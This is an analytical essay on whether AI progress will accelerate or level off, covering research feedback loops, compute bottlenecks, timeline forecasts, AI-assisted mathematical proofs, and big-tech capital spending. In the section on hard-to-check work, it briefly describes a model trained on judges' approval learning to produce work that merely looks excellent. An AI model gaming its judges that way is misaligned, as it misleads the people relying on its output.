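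That would be enough if research effort doubled whenever software became twice as efficient. But people still do part of the work, so the paper estimates how much more research gets done when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Multiplying A by *e* (about 2.7) raises a model's score by around 6.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

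The actual productivity gain seems to have been about 9% per point. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its technical staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is roughly equal to 16 successive gains of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, which would put the true gain per point below 9%. They also think the gain per point is rising.

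Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If λ and β both equal 1 and a company adds no people or chips, each doubling takes twice as long as the last without help from AI, and about 1.35 times as long with a 9% gain per point.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. The paper lists one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the observed 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has been growing much faster than the paper assumes, the same progress took more effort, and the threshold should be higher. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

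### Experiments need chips

The main objection to this view is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need compute. A company might run a million AI researchers and still have only enough chips to try a few hundred of their ideas.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour L and experimental compute E are equally important, a standard formula for research effort is:

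I = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½E<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes I = √(L × E). The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when labour multiplies and experimental compute stays fixed.

| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

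When σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, like cooks and ovens. Extra cooks help only until every oven is full. With σ = 0.5, even infinite labour only doubles research effort, so an explosion that relies on labour alone cannot last. At σ = 1 the acceleration can continue, but effort rises only with the square root of A, so λ has to exceed 2β rather than β. When σ is above 1, enough extra labour can eventually make up for nearly any shortage of compute.

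Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model found that labour and compute were substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier models, they found that the two were complements. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about how large an experiment has to be. If small experiments are good enough, better software lets researchers run more of them on the same chips. But if researchers must test ideas on something close to a frontier model, and frontier models keep growing, they can test fewer ideas each year on the same chips.

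Training compute poses a related problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, AI researchers might discover excellent methods that bring little benefit until the company builds a bigger data centre.

The need for human work could also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. If training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even reducing that process's compute to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause "growth spurts" that stop when the part AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

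*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest goes quickly at first and then slows to the pace of the people on ladders. A burst of AI discoveries is therefore weak evidence of lasting acceleration, unless the AI is also becoming able to make harder discoveries.

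### Why the bottleneck might not bind soon

Even if labour and compute are complements, the limit could be far away. In the formula above, infinite labour can multiply research effort by only 2 when σ = 0.5, but by 512 when σ = 0.9. The explosion eventually ends in both cases, but in the second it could transform the technology first. Sceptics therefore have to show that σ is well below 1.

Better researchers also get more from each experiment. They can drop bad ideas before testing them, design smaller tests, and notice sooner when a run has failed. An AI with better judgment than the best human researchers might learn as much from ten experiments as they do from a hundred. Chips would still limit the number of experiments, but this would slow research less.

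The stock of chips is also growing, because the investment loop funds experiments as well as training. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and find that it makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. But they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop, because making chips and building data centres takes time. The investment loop also makes the argument depend on investors' willingness to pay.

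### Forecasts of superhuman researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, defines some of its milestones by what an AI company would choose. An Automated Coder exists when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also forecasts Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

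In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development substantially.

They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
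|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

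The dates are close together, but the methods aren't independent. They rely heavily on recent evidence from Anthropic, especially a METR report that found progress there had roughly doubled in speed. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of as much acceleration as the group now infers from that report. Keeping only the runs that fit the new estimate makes the model match the evidence, but it doesn't explain why the model was wrong.

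It is also hard to know what measured level of ability would count as reaching a milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's time horizons to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, but they didn't know how long a horizon it would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Thomas Kwa of METR built a much simpler version of the group's model, with eight parameters. In February 2026, this version predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, according to METR's list of *Notes*.

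In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its Anthropic report. She reasons that progress comes from both training compute and better methods, so if the two had contributed equally and compute kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. She uses a range of two to three times.

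Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally and that σ = 1, so finding methods two to three times faster requires speeding up labour by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she roughly estimates that labour must speed up ten times. Each researcher would then, in effect, do ten days' work in one day. If better models keep increasing this speed-up and the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

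The weak point of this view is its claim that the speed-up will compound. By Cotra's own reasoning, the remaining ideas keep getting harder, so AI has to give researchers a bigger and bigger speed-up just to hold progress at its new pace. For progress to accelerate further, the speed-up has to grow even faster. One year in which progress doubled in speed is consistent with either sustained acceleration or a temporary burst.

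In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that much of the doubling came from more experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. If experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, then under one model of the process, progress would have sped up by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI. This boost could last only as long as the company could keep increasing its supply of chips.

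Tadepalli also questions the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. An AI could excel at training experiments, which give results in hours, and still lack the data to learn how to run a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in narrow, easily checked work than across all work, at least in the near term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a short gap between the two stages, because a company could use its AI researchers to build more general systems. But he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

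Lifland and colleagues hope that the condition on their forecast is not met. They think companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

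## The view that progress will slow down or level off

People who expect a slowdown disagree about what will cause it. Some think companies will soon be unable to keep adding chips at the present rate, so models will improve more slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that models may keep improving quickly but expect society to take decades to change. Others think language models lack some essential ability and will level off until somebody invents a different kind of system. These views imply different results for the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2030. The first group would expect it to be rising more slowly than now, Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for it to be rising as fast as ever, and the last group would expect it to be flat.

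### Slower growth in compute

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that training compute will grow more slowly because bigger computing projects take longer to complete.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated how much a compute slowdown would hold back growth in METR's time horizon. They start from the Jones equation, in which research effort produces better methods, which get harder to find. They measure effort only by the compute available for experiments and leave out researchers. As they acknowledge, this rules out by assumption an explosion driven by AI researchers.

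In this model, developers need chips both to train models and to test new methods. Suppose a company doubles its compute for both. On the paper's estimates, the extra training compute multiplies the time horizon by 1.37. The extra experiments eventually make the methods 1.93 times as efficient, which multiplies the horizon by a further 1.35. Together, these effects multiply the horizon by 1.85, which is nearly a doubling. OpenAI's record looks similar, since its research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. So if compute began to double every 14 months instead of every seven, the horizon would also double every 14 months. If compute stopped growing, methods would still improve, but more and more slowly.

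Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that compute will grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them would happen after 2028.

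They checked the link between compute and horizon on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods but differ in compute. The horizon rose with compute roughly as the theory predicts, though it flattened a little for the largest models. If that flattening is real, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the equation changes little, because halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more.

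GPT-6 Astra reached a one-week horizon by November 2026, earlier than either the old trend or the slowdown forecast implied. A working month is about four working weeks, or two doublings, so the old trend put a one-week horizon in about 2028 and the slowdown forecast put it in about 2030. The claim that slower compute growth means slower progress could still be true, because the projected slowdown hasn't started. But unless compute growth sped up just as much, something the forecasting model leaves out must have made the horizon grow faster. The move to reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate.

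The early arrival also weakens the forecast because a chip shortage can only delay milestones that haven't been reached when it begins. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach one month in mid-2027, before compute growth is due to slow.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, took a middle position. It predicted that limits on compute would slow the horizon's growth somewhat, and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also said that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. The most capable models have now reached that length, so the slowdown from compute limits and the speedup from automated research could arrive within a year or two of each other.

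Forecasters who expect slower progress may still expect a lot of it. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel, 2026). But he also gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the episode, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan in either case.

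### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change society the way those did, through people and organisations that take a long time to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new methods, creating useful products and adopting those products, and argue that each moves at its own speed. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but a hospital that wants to rely on it has to buy a product, test it, retrain staff and decide who is responsible when it fails. They therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

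Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI made discovery instantaneous, patients would still wait eight years. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) treats this kind of bottleneck as something to work on, for instance by asking whether computer simulations could replace some trials. But a smarter model doesn't remove the bottleneck by itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes this point central to its thesis, arguing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design.

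This view is mostly a claim about the use of AI. The original essay explicitly doesn't predict that AI progress will stop, and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities "to continue improving quickly". A new benchmark record is therefore not evidence against their view. Slow uptake in offices also doesn't show that models are close to a ceiling, although people often cite it as evidence of one.

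Adoption has been fast by one measure. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But somebody who asks a chatbot to rewrite an email counts as a user even if their employer works as before. In his slides on the *AI as Normal Technology* thesis, Narayanan distinguishes early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps with AI, from later adaptation. The forecast of decades is mainly about adaptation, and user counts are weak evidence of it.

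The thesis includes some claims about capability. Narayanan argues that most tasks are unlike chess, where people's limited ability to calculate leaves machines a lot of room to do better. Election forecasting is plausibly different from chess because much of the outcome depends on chance, so even an ideal forecaster might beat a good human team only slightly. The essay predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that both predictions are already false or soon will be. Even so, the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

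Narayanan later qualified the framework in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*. He said it holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Slow adoption could still slow progress in capability indirectly, because the investment loop depends on customers paying for each new model. A company that takes ten years to reorganise its work around AI may not pay much in the first three.

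### Missing abilities

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models. In talks in 2023 he gave a mathematical reason why they were doomed. A model writes one fragment at a time. If each fragment has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then:

probability that an answer of *n* fragments is correct = (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

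With an error rate of one in a thousand fragments, an answer of 1,000 fragments would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 fragments almost never. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent. But a model can correct a mistake it detects, and reinforcement learning rewards models for reaching the right final answer. Models now finish tasks that involve far more than 10,000 fragments, so the argument fails at least for those tasks.

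In July 2026, LeCun said that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He argued that a small child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. He left Meta after 12 years and started a company, AMI, with a reported $1 billion, to build "world models", systems that learn to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does.

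LeCun offers some experimental support. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) describes a study he and Randall Balestriero released in October 2026, in which a small model with well-chosen training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. The result suggests that another approach could be much more efficient for some purposes, but it doesn't show that language models are about to stop improving.

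By October, LeCun had also made an exception for mathematics and software development. In other fields, he said in Seoul, today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, as reported in the Korean news article *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). Those two fields make up much of AI research. If AI can do original work in them, it might help find the new kind of system that LeCun thinks is necessary.

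The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind these models, was "hitting a wall". Models then improved enormously, so this was wrong as a forecast of their overall progress. His narrower 2024 prediction, that methods relying on verification would help more with mathematics than with other subjects, has held up better. He maintains in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) that AI is still too untrustworthy for many applications and that general human-level AI has not arrived.

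Another criticism concerns how models learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns what happens when it acts. Training with rewards partly addresses this objection, because the model acts and learns from the result. But its parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use, so although it can read notes about a past mistake, it doesn't otherwise become more skilled through its work, as a new employee can.

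Patel spent about a year and a half arguing that this gap limits what models are worth to an employer, and early in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he had changed his mind, partly because of AI's progress on tasks with checkable results and what this implied for AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best experts in every field by 2030.

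Patel still thinks the missing abilities matter. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. His new forecast relies on automated research producing better systems quickly, in which case a missing ability would cause a delay, perhaps a short one.

People who make this kind of claim argue that models lack an ability now and that present methods can't supply it. The first point is often easy to show. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work as persistent weaknesses. The second point is much harder to show, and a list of current failures doesn't establish it. Even if it is true, progress levels off only until somebody finds a method that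 works, and LeCun's billion dollars is one sign that people are already funding the search.

### Does human text set a ceiling?

One argument for a plateau is based on how models are trained rather than on specific abilities they lack. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote. A perfect predictor would reproduce human writing, including its mistakes, and would get no extra reward for being more accurate than the writer. So a system trained on human text should approach human level and then stop improving.

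Even for pretraining alone, the argument has gaps. A model can combine the knowledge of millions of writers, each of whom knows only a small part of it. Prediction can also be harder than writing, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out. If a page gives the product of two very large primes and then the primes themselves, the writer only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model predicting the primes would have to factor the product, which perhaps no one can do. The training objective therefore doesn't limit models to human level, though a real model may stop improving long before it predicts perfectly.

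Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks weakens the argument much more. Suppose a model solves a certain problem once in every 1,000 attempts on average. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A program checks the answers and picks out any success, and training makes the reasoning that led to it more likely. After many rounds on many problems, the model succeeds more often and occasionally solves problems that once looked hopeless, and those new successes are used for further training.

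The checker marks an answer as correct whether or not any person could have found it, so the process has no built-in limit at human level. But the model needs some initial skill. If it would succeed only once in a billion attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail, and training will have nothing to reinforce. Human text provides that skill, which makes some early successes possible.

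Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good training data might be overcome fairly smoothly by having models learn from their own actions in simulations and in the real world. They think it just as possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.

Mathematics has provided the clearest test of the ceiling argument. A proof can be very hard to find but easy to check, particularly if it is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. If AI had levelled off near the ability of the people who wrote its training text, it should have struggled with problems that none of them had been able to solve.

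Instead, AI solved several in 2026, including some listed by Genewein and colleagues. One result showed that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can develop infinite values in a finite time when an outside force acts on it. Another, with a proof in Lean, settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about how much faster quantum computers can be. The list also includes candidate refutations, by OpenAI and Anthropic models, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a well-known kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

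The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers all lie on a single line. Mathematicians had long known that the zeros were less than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had already proved that the distance was at most 3/8 (Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The new proof, written in 17.4 million lines of Lean, showed that the distance is zero.

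Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified the proof. He also quotes Yudkowsky, who notes that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. Yudkowsky thinks this result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. When AI solves a problem that few people were watching, the problem may just have happened to suit AI.

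Marcus calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubts that AI could have managed it alone. Alpöge is an exceptional mathematician and worked with Claude for months. Marcus's doubt is a fair objection to the claim that Claude proved the hypothesis by itself. It is a weaker defense of the view that AI progress will hit a ceiling, because exceptional mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without Claude and had not solved it. Alpöge himself says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Anthropic also reported that its model found the core algorithm for the Exponential Time Hypothesis result with no human input.

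The ceiling argument is therefore wrong as a general law about systems trained on human text, though it may still hold for some kinds of work.

### Work that is hard to check

Marcus's stronger objection is that mathematics has tools that other fields lack. Claude and Alpöge could check their steps with Lean and draw on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that a large community built over years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. He compares the proof to the 1997 victory of the computer Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers questions about medicine. But a general-purpose model can be much better at some tasks than others.

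LeCun similarly said, in Imperatrice (2026), *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, that an AI that still can't drive is "a strange sort of superintelligence". Self-driving cars exist, and Kapoor and colleagues describe them as safer than human drivers, but companies developed those systems specifically for driving.

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. These tests are weak evidence about 2028, because there are few of them and models are changing quickly. But they show that an AI can be outstanding at proofs and still fail at a related kind of intellectual work.

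When no program can tell whether an essay or a research plan is good, developers have to use human judgment, or a second model trained to imitate it. The first model then learns to produce work that the judges like. It can surpass the judges at this, since most people can recognise a better novel than they could write. But once the judges can't tell an excellent plan from one that merely looks excellent, training no longer favours the excellent one. Human ability therefore still sets something like a ceiling on these tasks, at the best work people can recognise.

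Much valuable work is harder to check than a proof but has a more objective result than an essay. Examples include whether a drug helps patients and whether a business plan makes money. Training on such results could in principle take a model past human level, since a patient's recovery doesn't depend on what any expert believed. But getting the results takes time and money. A computer can check thousands of short proofs in a day, while nobody can run thousands of ten-year business plans to see which ones work. Simulations help only to the extent that they resemble the real thing.

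The disagreement about a plateau is therefore partly about how easily AI research can be checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. A researcher can measure whether a new training recipe lowers the loss, sometimes within hours, but it takes much longer to find out whether a research question was worth asking or whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a frontier model. If progress on the quickly tested parts is enough to produce better methods for everything else, a plateau on open-ended work might not last long. If it isn't, AI could go on proving theorems that no person can while its research plans stay about as good as those of the people who judge them.

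## Can spending and competition keep rising?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) in the third quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies spent roughly $250 billion in all of 2024. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), and now plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026.

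For years these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, with plenty left over. But the four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year before. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

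If Amazon's cloud business keeps doubling its capital expenditure every year, as it just did, more of the money will have to come from lenders and shareholders. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors "We can fund this plan", and he thinks the cloud business can grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. But revenue that grows by 40% a year can't keep paying for investment that doubles.

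Much of the future spending is already under contract. The total in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) covers these four companies and Oracle, and includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Alphabet alone has promised $924 billion in purchases and another $152 billion, mostly in leases that haven't started. Together, these are more than five times its capital expenditure for this year. Such contracts make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they also increase the losses if customer demand falls short.

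Two of the most important customers are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined revenue had reached $100 billion a year by July. 金融界's *美四大科技巨头，竞逐AI，合计承诺投入近2.4万亿美元* (2026), citing the Financial Times, points out that the build-out depends partly on whether these two can keep raising money. So the richest companies in the world are building partly for customers that pay them with investors' money.

### The trend to 2030

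An increase from $410 billion to $740 billion in a year multiplies spending by 1.8. Four more years at that rate would take spending to $740 billion × 1.8<sup>4</sup>, or about $7.8 trillion, in 2030.

There are already signs of slower growth. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend about $1 trillion in 2027, only 1.35 times as much as the year before. The table compares spending at the two growth rates with world output. World output is a little over $120 trillion a year and would reach about $150 trillion in 2030 if it grew by 5% a year in dollars.

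| Year | Spending at 1.8× a year | Share of world output | Spending at 1.35× a year | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 1.0% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% | $1.4 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2029 | $4.3 trillion | 3.0% | $1.8 trillion | 1.3% |
| 2030 | $7.8 trillion | 5.2% | $2.5 trillion | 1.7% |

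The faster path would take a very large share of the world's resources, though it isn't physically absurd. Investment of all kinds, including houses, roads and factories, comes to about a quarter of world output, and four companies would be doing a fifth of that investment. They would be investing nearly five times their total combined revenue in 2025, which was roughly $1.6 trillion.

How much would customers have to pay to make it worthwhile? Alphabet's accounts give a rough way to work this out. About 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the other 35% goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40. Suppose the buildings last 20 years on average and investors want a return of 10% a year. Then every $100 of spending has to earn:

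65/6 + 35/20 + 10 ≈ $23 a year

Earnings here are what companies have left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. They have to earn about $170 billion a year on their 2026 spending alone. On the faster path, they would spend $16.6 trillion between 2026 and 2030 and have to earn about $3.7 trillion a year on it. On the slower path, they would have to earn about $1.7 trillion a year. If competition makes chips obsolete in three years instead of six, the $3.7 trillion rises to $5.5 trillion.

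These are large sums, but workers worldwide earn roughly half of all output, so their pay would total $75 trillion in 2030. AI that did work worth 5% of that could justify the faster path if AI companies captured the value. However, competition may well force them to pass much of it on to customers.

Revenue has been growing quickly enough to keep this possibility alive. To get from $100 billion in mid-2026 to $3.7 trillion at the end of 2030, sales would have to multiply by about 2.2 every year. OpenAI's grew more than threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But it started from $2 billion, and very few companies of any kind keep up such growth once they are large. (Sales by the two AI developers also aren't the only way to recover the money. Meta, for example, can use its chips to sell more advertising.)

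The companies' own resources and credit could plausibly sustain the recent spending trend for another year or two. For the trend to continue to 2030, AI would have to become one of the largest industries in the world within about four years. Forecasters who expect AI to automate most office work by then will find this unremarkable, but others should expect spending to fall below the trend. Using the trend to predict the automation is therefore close to circular, since the trend is unlikely to continue without it.

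### Chips and electricity

More spending produces more AI progress only if suppliers can provide the chips and power. Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it was growing roughly sixfold a year.

This is still faster than spending, because each new generation of chips does more work for the money. If spending grows 1.8-fold and computing power 2.5-fold, a dollar buys about 40% more computing each year. The comparison is loose, because the four companies aren't the only buyers and they also pay for buildings. Even if spending stopped growing, new capacity would keep rising for as long as chips kept improving.

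The slower growth matters more for the largest training runs. According to the OECD, the compute used to train frontier models has more than quadrupled every year since 2010. If the world's supply of compute grows only 2.5-fold a year while the largest run quadruples, that run's share of the supply grows 1.6-fold a year. A developer whose largest run used 5% of the supply would need about a third of it four years later. No developer can sustain that indefinitely, so growth in training compute has to slow towards the growth rate of the total supply.

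Electricity may be the tighter limit. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI judged power to be the most restrictive of four constraints on training, followed by chip manufacturing. They expected the biggest single site in 2030 to draw between 1 and 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers can get around this limit by splitting a training run across several sites. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that such a network might draw between 2 and 45 gigawatts, a range too wide to tell a forecaster much.

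Epoch AI has also estimated that leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If so, computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year needs about 1.8 times as much electricity each year, or ten times as much after four years. Power companies aren't used to demand growing this fast. The typical American power project that opened in 2023 had requested a grid connection nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). Data-centre owners can install their own gas turbines, but turbine makers also have a backlog of orders.

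Chip supply has similar delays. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies make the fast memory that goes with them. A new factory takes years to build. When supply can't expand quickly, extra money mostly raises prices. Spending could then rise sharply while the number of new chips barely changes, and a forecaster who tracks only dollars would miss the difference.

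Physical delays have already reduced some planned spending. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, saying that other companies were late in delivering capacity. The cut is tiny next to $170 billion, but it shows that spending can fall short of plan without anyone losing faith in AI.

### What a crash would do

Investors can lose most of their money on a technology that goes on to succeed. British railways in the 1840s are the classic case. Railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845 but had lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850, according to *Boom and Bust* (Quinn and Turner, 2020), a history of financial bubbles. Companies abandoned many of the lines Parliament had authorised.

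But they built many others. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, more than 6,000 in 1850 and around 10,000 by 1860. Most of the growth in the late 1840s came while share prices were falling, because companies had already started the work and could make shareholders pay the instalments they owed on their shares. At its peak in 1847, railway building took up about 7% of Britain's national income. That is more than the 5% of world output in the faster path to 2030, so an economy can devote that much to one new technology, though Britain did so only briefly.

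The telecoms boom around 2000 is closer to the present one, because companies built for a growth rate that didn't exist. Many people repeated the claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko (2003), in *Internet Traffic Growth*, found that it was doubling about once a year. That was still very fast, but far too slow to fill the cables, and most of the new fibre went unused for years. The telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.

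The installed network survived the crash much better than the laboratories that were improving it. People kept using the Internet throughout, and the cheap spare fibre later helped carry online video. But Nortel, a Canadian maker of optical equipment, cut about two-thirds of its workforce, and Bell Labs, whose scientists had invented the transistor, shrank along with its owner, Lucent.

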